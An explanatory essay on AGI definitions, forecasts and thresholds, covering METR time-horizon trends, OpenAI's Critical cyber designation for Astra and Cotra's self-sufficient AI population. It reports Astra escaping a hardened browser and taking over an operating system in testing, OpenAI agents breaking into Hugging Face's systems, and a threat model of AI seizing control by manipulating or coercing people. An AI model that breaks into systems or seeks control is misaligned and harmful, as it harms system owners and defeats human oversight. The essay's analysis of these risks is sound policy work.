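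Three months later, METR estimated that the acceleration from AI was five months *ahead* of the scenario. Actual progress can't have sped up that much between August and November, so most of the change must come from new information about what Anthropic's models were already doing. Much of that information is hidden from the public.

### Objections to the trend

Some critics think the METR data are too thin. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in that range. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors says that good tasks are hard to produce, so METR made the fewest it could while keeping the error bars acceptable,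 but the risk of inflated scores remains.

Gary Marcus objects that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Kwa and colleagues found that success fell steadily as tasks got longer, with length accounting for about 80% of the variation in their fit. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) partly supports Marcus. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models' horizons passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which probably inflated the measured growth. This can't explain the growth in the year to February 2026, when the best horizon rose from 1 hour to 12, doubling about every 100 days.

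The tasks are also tidier than real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who infer from the graph that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR largely agrees, and one of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. If that holds in real workplaces, messiness delays the arrival date without changing the rate of improvement.

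In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam denies that the trend holds, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted, and that the gap was widening.

This is the most serious objection because it concerns the rate of growth as well as the level. But the period is only four months, and OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over. If they gave better models harder work, success rates would rise more slowly than ability. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures and is the company where METR found the acceleration. A fairer comparison would give each new model the same set of real assignments from June 2026.

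## Whether to track arrival dates, specific thresholds or trends

Definitions, declarations and forecasts of AGI differ most in what happens after somebody decides a system qualifies. The table compares the main ones and adds OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, which is a threshold for a single dangerous ability.

| Case | Tasks | Comparison group | Threshold | Who decides | What follows |
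|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Economically valuable work | "Humans" | Better at most of it | OpenAI's board | Under the old contract, Microsoft lost its rights to the system |
| DeepMind's levels, 2023 | Most cognitive tasks | Adults with the relevant skill | 50th percentile for Competent AGI | Nobody named | Nothing |
| AGI Score, 2025 | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | 100% | Whoever runs the test | Nothing |
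| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Unfamiliar games | First-time players | Human efficiency on private games | ARC Prize | Prize money, for competition entries only |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professionals of 2025 | Better at 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Most of its own panel | A forecast resolves |
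| Microsoft–OpenAI contract, October 2025 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Microsoft loses exclusivity, research access and its revenue share |
| The same contract, April 2026 | None | None | The end of 2030 and of 2032 | The calendar | Payments stop, then the licence ends |
| OpenAI's research intern, September 2026 | Well-defined research tasks, some lasting days | A skilled researcher, for task length only | "Can carry out" the tasks | OpenAI | No known obligation |
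| Brockman's "AGI era", September 2026 | None stated | None stated | None stated | "The reader" | No known obligation |
| US executive order, September 2026 | Whatever US law calls AI | None | None | The president | Federal agencies change their wording |
| OpenAI's Critical level, September 2026 | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems | None | Either of two written conditions | OpenAI | Stricter controls and restricted access |

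Few definitions of AGI have both detailed criteria and real consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute has one of the most careful definitions, but a system that met it would only settle a forecast. The October 2025 contract attached large sums to a definition that outsiders couldn't read.

### The case that AGI is not a milestone

Kapoor and Narayanan think little should follow from a declaration of AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, written just after OpenAI released o3, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which unmistakably worked and changed the world order almost at once. They don't expect AGI to be as easy to recognize or to change the world as quickly.

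They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a serious flaw in each:

- **Impact.** These definitions describe the state of the world and not the AI system, which is their objection to economic tests.
- **Internals.** Whether a system truly understands cause and effect is hard to observe, and a system can pass behavioural tests such as Turing's without understanding anything in the way people do.
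- **Behaviour.** In practice this means benchmarks, and developers can build systems that beat a benchmark without being useful.

Kapoor and Narayanan care about impact, which they expect to take decades to appear. They conclude that people can identify AGI only in retrospect.

They also separate capability, which belongs to the AI system, from power, which people give it. A model might be able to design a drug trial, but it can't run one unless people let it order the drugs and recruit the patients. A safety regulator therefore can't tell from a declaration of AGI how much harm a system can do. AGI is also a poor goal for governments, because the people running a "Manhattan Project for AGI" couldn't know when they had succeeded.

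Critics mostly attack the claim about speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to an earlier essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, argues that adoption is slow because of institutions, not the technology. It compares AI with search engines and smartphones, which spread in years rather than decades. But it concedes that the pair are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, and most definitions of AGI are about that kind of impact.

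One of their examples is now dated. They noted that nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, a task people find trivial. Axios reports that in OpenAI's demonstration of Astra, the model booked a tennis court while it handled other tasks. A company's own demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, but the gap they pointed to between AI and people has plainly narrowed.

Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for recursive self-improvement. They doubt that it will lead to runaway progress, but they could be wrong, so they want early warning systems for it. They object that definitions of AGI don't measure recursive self-improvement, so they don't oppose watching for a specific capability.

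### What the Critical designation triggered

OpenAI's handling of Astra offers a direct comparison between a specific threshold and the AGI label. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that each level requires. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find flaws unknown to a program's makers, and develop working attacks on them, in many well-protected real-world systems.
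- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Without waiting to be sure, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

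OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting with an ordinary user's access.

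OpenAI then limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

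Two days later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, and no known obligation followed. By Tech Trenches' count, he spoke 129 days after the contract change that removed the AGI trigger. Hindustan Times reported that Altman had called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" days before the launch.

The contrast supports Kapoor and Narayanan on AGI, since the declaration gave nobody anything to do, but it counts against extending their argument to every threshold. Nothing about Astra refutes the claim in their essay's subtitle that no capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts", but a threshold can be a good reason to act even without them. A doctor may start treatment once a patient's blood pressure passes a set number, although the risk rises smoothly below and above it.

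OpenAI's response also fits their distinction between capability and power, because the restrictions reduced what most users could do with Astra without changing its underlying ability.

The Critical level worked as a trigger because OpenAI had decided in advance what it would have to do once a model reached that level. A company could attach duties to AGI in the same way, as the Microsoft contract once did. But the contract's definition of AGI was vague, and Microsoft and OpenAI had opposing interests in whether it had been met. OpenAI could apply its cyber threshold alone and had a particular harm in mind.

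Kapoor and Narayanan point out that declaring AGI can help a company's valuation, sales and recruitment. Declaring a model Critical, however, delays its release and limits what the company can sell, so the admission is somewhat more credible, even if a reputation for dangerous power can also help promote the company.

OpenAI is still policing itself, since it wrote the conditions, ran most of the tests it described and chose the restrictions. Words such as "many" and "hardened" also leave it plenty of room for interpretation. The threshold doesn't explain every delay, either. OpenAI attributes a two-week pause in some of Astra's training to the July incident, not involving Astra, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI also made new access arrangements after the first ones. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes a November model based on Astra and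 designed to keep vulnerability research within its permitted scope.

### Naming the milestone

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, wants people to name the milestone they mean instead of discussing when AGI will arrive. She compares AGI to a cloud, which is easy to point at from a distance. Twenty years ago, every definition of AGI was far from what machines could do, so the word indicated a direction well enough. By 2026, AI had met some definitions and was nowhere near others. One person might now use "AGI" for o3 with its tools, another for AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third for a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain.

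Toner finds that people mostly use the term for two purposes. Some want to predict a sharp change in how the world works, and she advises them to name what would cause it. Her examples include fully automated AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion, and AI as adaptable as people, which could permanently destroy jobs. Others only want to say that AI still has a long way to go, and they can say that without the term.

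Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman saw computer use as a possible start of the AGI era. If he had claimed only that Astra could use a computer as well as a person, others could have tested the claim. Business Standard reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored about seven percentage points higher. Comparing Astra with people on the same tasks would largely settle whether it uses a computer as well as they do.

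A named milestone can still be vague. "Fully automated AI research" could mean that AI does the work without help or does it better than people would. OpenAI gave its research intern a name, a purpose and a deadline but no pass rate. Consciousness, another of Toner's examples, has no accepted test.

Her advice about superintelligence was soon out of date. She considered it a reasonable single term for AI far beyond today's, because no existing system was close enough for people to dispute its meaning. Before the end of 2026, the US government had applied the word to all AI, and Musk had announced that superintelligence was here.

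### A self-sufficient AI population

One of Toner's suggested milestones comes from Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI could take over the world. At the start of 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she proposed asking when there will be a self-sufficient AI population. This means a set of AI systems, along with their supporting machines and factories, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

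To pass, the AI systems would first have to keep themselves running, using robots they control to repair power stations, replace worn-out chips and maintain the buildings. Next, they would have to multiply. They could begin by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need to mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, and build data centres and power supplies. To keep growing, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the pollution they caused and protect themselves from geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take new science well beyond what people know.

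The test is extremely strict, because a single missing ability could be fatal. Suppose survival depends on 100 separate steps, and the AI systems have an independent 99% chance of keeping each one going. Their chance of managing all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. This estimate is too low if they can work around a failure, as Cotra thinks they might.

She thinks a self-sufficient population is possible within five years, by early 2031, and more likely than not within ten. Many people who say AGI already exists would find those dates absurd. She regards this as a strength of the question, because it reveals a disagreement about the future that the word "AGI" obscures.

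The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If people still ran the power stations, even AI systems capable of running them might fail once the people were gone. Cotra accepts this because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

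Cotra disagrees substantively with Kapoor and Narayanan here. In their terms, she is forecasting AI's power, while they expect people to withhold power from AI and adoption to take decades. Her estimate is plausible for AI laboratories, which are already handing over much of their own programming to AI. It is harder to believe for mines and electricity grids, where mistakes are dangerous and equipment lasts for decades, although she suggests that AI companies could buy or build those parts of the supply chain themselves.

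Nobody can run the full test. Cotra expects a period in which people still do a few jobs and nobody knows whether they are replaceable. Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty by listing the jobs people still do in the supply chain, or by having a chip factory run for a month without staff.

AI self-sufficiency would come too late as a warning, so safety measures can't wait for it. The milestone is linked to danger because AI systems that killed everyone before they could support themselves would destroy themselves too. But Cotra warns that AI could take control while it still depended on people for physical work, perhaps by manipulating or coercing them.

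### The record of dated predictions

Cotra attaches dates to her milestone, which is useful because schools, governments and armies have to plan for particular years, and because others can score a dated prediction afterwards. One common method, the Brier score, counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, then squares the difference between that number and the probability the forecaster gave. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of something by 2030 scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. It takes many such scores, say fifty, to judge a forecaster's track record.

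Tracking an arrival date works only if people can tell whether the event occurred. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, found that they were often too imprecise to judge. Famous predictions about AI have the same problem.

| Prediction | Due | Checkable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957: machines will handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future" | No date | No | None possible |
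| The same lecture, published in 1958: a computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules forbid it | 1968 | Yes | Wrong; Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do "any work a man can do" | 1985 | Easy to refute, hard to confirm | Wrong |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: "within a generation" the problem of creating AI will "substantially be solved" | Unclear | Barely | Wrong on most readings |
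| David Levy, 1968: no computer will beat him at chess within ten years | 1978 | Yes | Right |
| Levy, 1996: Kasparov will beat Deep Blue 6–0 | 1996 | Yes | Wrong; Kasparov won 4–2 |
| Elon Musk: AGI will arrive in 2026 | End of 2026 | Only with a definition | Depends on the definition |

Simon and Newell, two founders of AI research, made a checkable prediction and an uncheckable one in the same lecture. University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science* lists the checkable one, about chess, from the published version. It was off by almost three decades, but people learned something from its failure. Conversable Economist (2020) quotes the other, which can never be shown wrong because it sets no deadline.

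Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* traces the prediction to his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. The prediction was so broad that a single job no machine could do in 1985 was enough to refute it, without a definition of AGI. Confirming it would have been much harder, since someone would have had to check every kind of work.

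These failures don't show that dated predictions are usually too optimistic, because McCreary chose them for *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* on the basis that they had failed in that way. Levy, a chess master who bet against the AI researchers of his day, was right to be cautious in 1968, but in 1996 he was too confident in Kasparov.

Forecasts of when AI would accomplish specific tasks have been both too early and too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares experts' predicted dates with what happened. Experts expected AI to beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020, but it still hadn't when the article appeared. They expected it to write Python code for standard algorithms in 2026, but it did so in 2021. A study from Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with prize money underestimated progress on benchmarks. Nobody could have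 measured these errors if the questions had been about "human-level AI".

Musk's forecast of AGI in 2026 sets a clear deadline but leaves unclear what would count as AGI. By November, AI had almost met One Useful Thing's definition but was far from meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's. On 22 November, Musk announced on X that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that he named no model and offered no specific evidence in the post. He was replying to a comment about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, which an Anthropic researcher had just claimed to have proved with Claude.

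LeCun answered that AI still couldn't drive a car in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Both arguments are inconclusive, since the proof concerns a single field and driving is a physical skill.

### Using trends to decide when to prepare

People who follow trends can avoid most arguments about labels by measuring how fast AI is improving at something and revising the estimate with each new model. But AI keeps improving beyond what the tests can measure, as it did with METR's longest tasks. It also happened with ExploitBench, where no later model could beat Astra's perfect score.

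A trend also doesn't show when the consequences begin. Models' success at writing attacks might have risen steadily from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra and beyond, but OpenAI would still have had to set a threshold for restricting access, based on a judgement about harm.

Developers can game a threshold, and a system with uneven abilities can pass one while remaining weak at closely related work, but trends can reveal both problems. In January, Cotra cited managing a profitable vending machine as something Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't do. By November, One Useful Thing had asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business, and the model had screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and produced the first issues of a sales newsletter. Designing a business is much easier to demonstrate than running one at a profit, so a "yes" on business ability would be misleading. Results on several related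 tasks over time would show which business skills had improved.

Trends are most useful for working out when to start preparing for a threshold. If an institution needs a certain time to prepare, it should start when the measure reaches

threshold ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a government needs 18 months to write new rules and wants them in place before AI can do a month's software work (167 hours) with 50% success. The table uses three of the doubling times estimated from METR's data.

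| Doubling time | Start when the time horizon reaches |
|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.3 hours |
| 4 months | 7.4 hours |
| 196 days | 24 hours |

GPT-5 passed the first of these points in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed the second in February 2026. The government only needs a reliable measurement at the starting point. It doesn't need to know the year AGI will arrive, or even be able to measure a 167-hour horizon. METR's suite could provide the starting measurement for the two faster trends but not for the slowest, because 24 hours is beyond the range METR trusts.

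Which doubling time the government should assume depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Drafting rules too early wastes some officials' time, so the government should probably assume the fastest plausible trend. If preparing meant closing training colleges for programmers, waiting for better evidence would be more reasonable.
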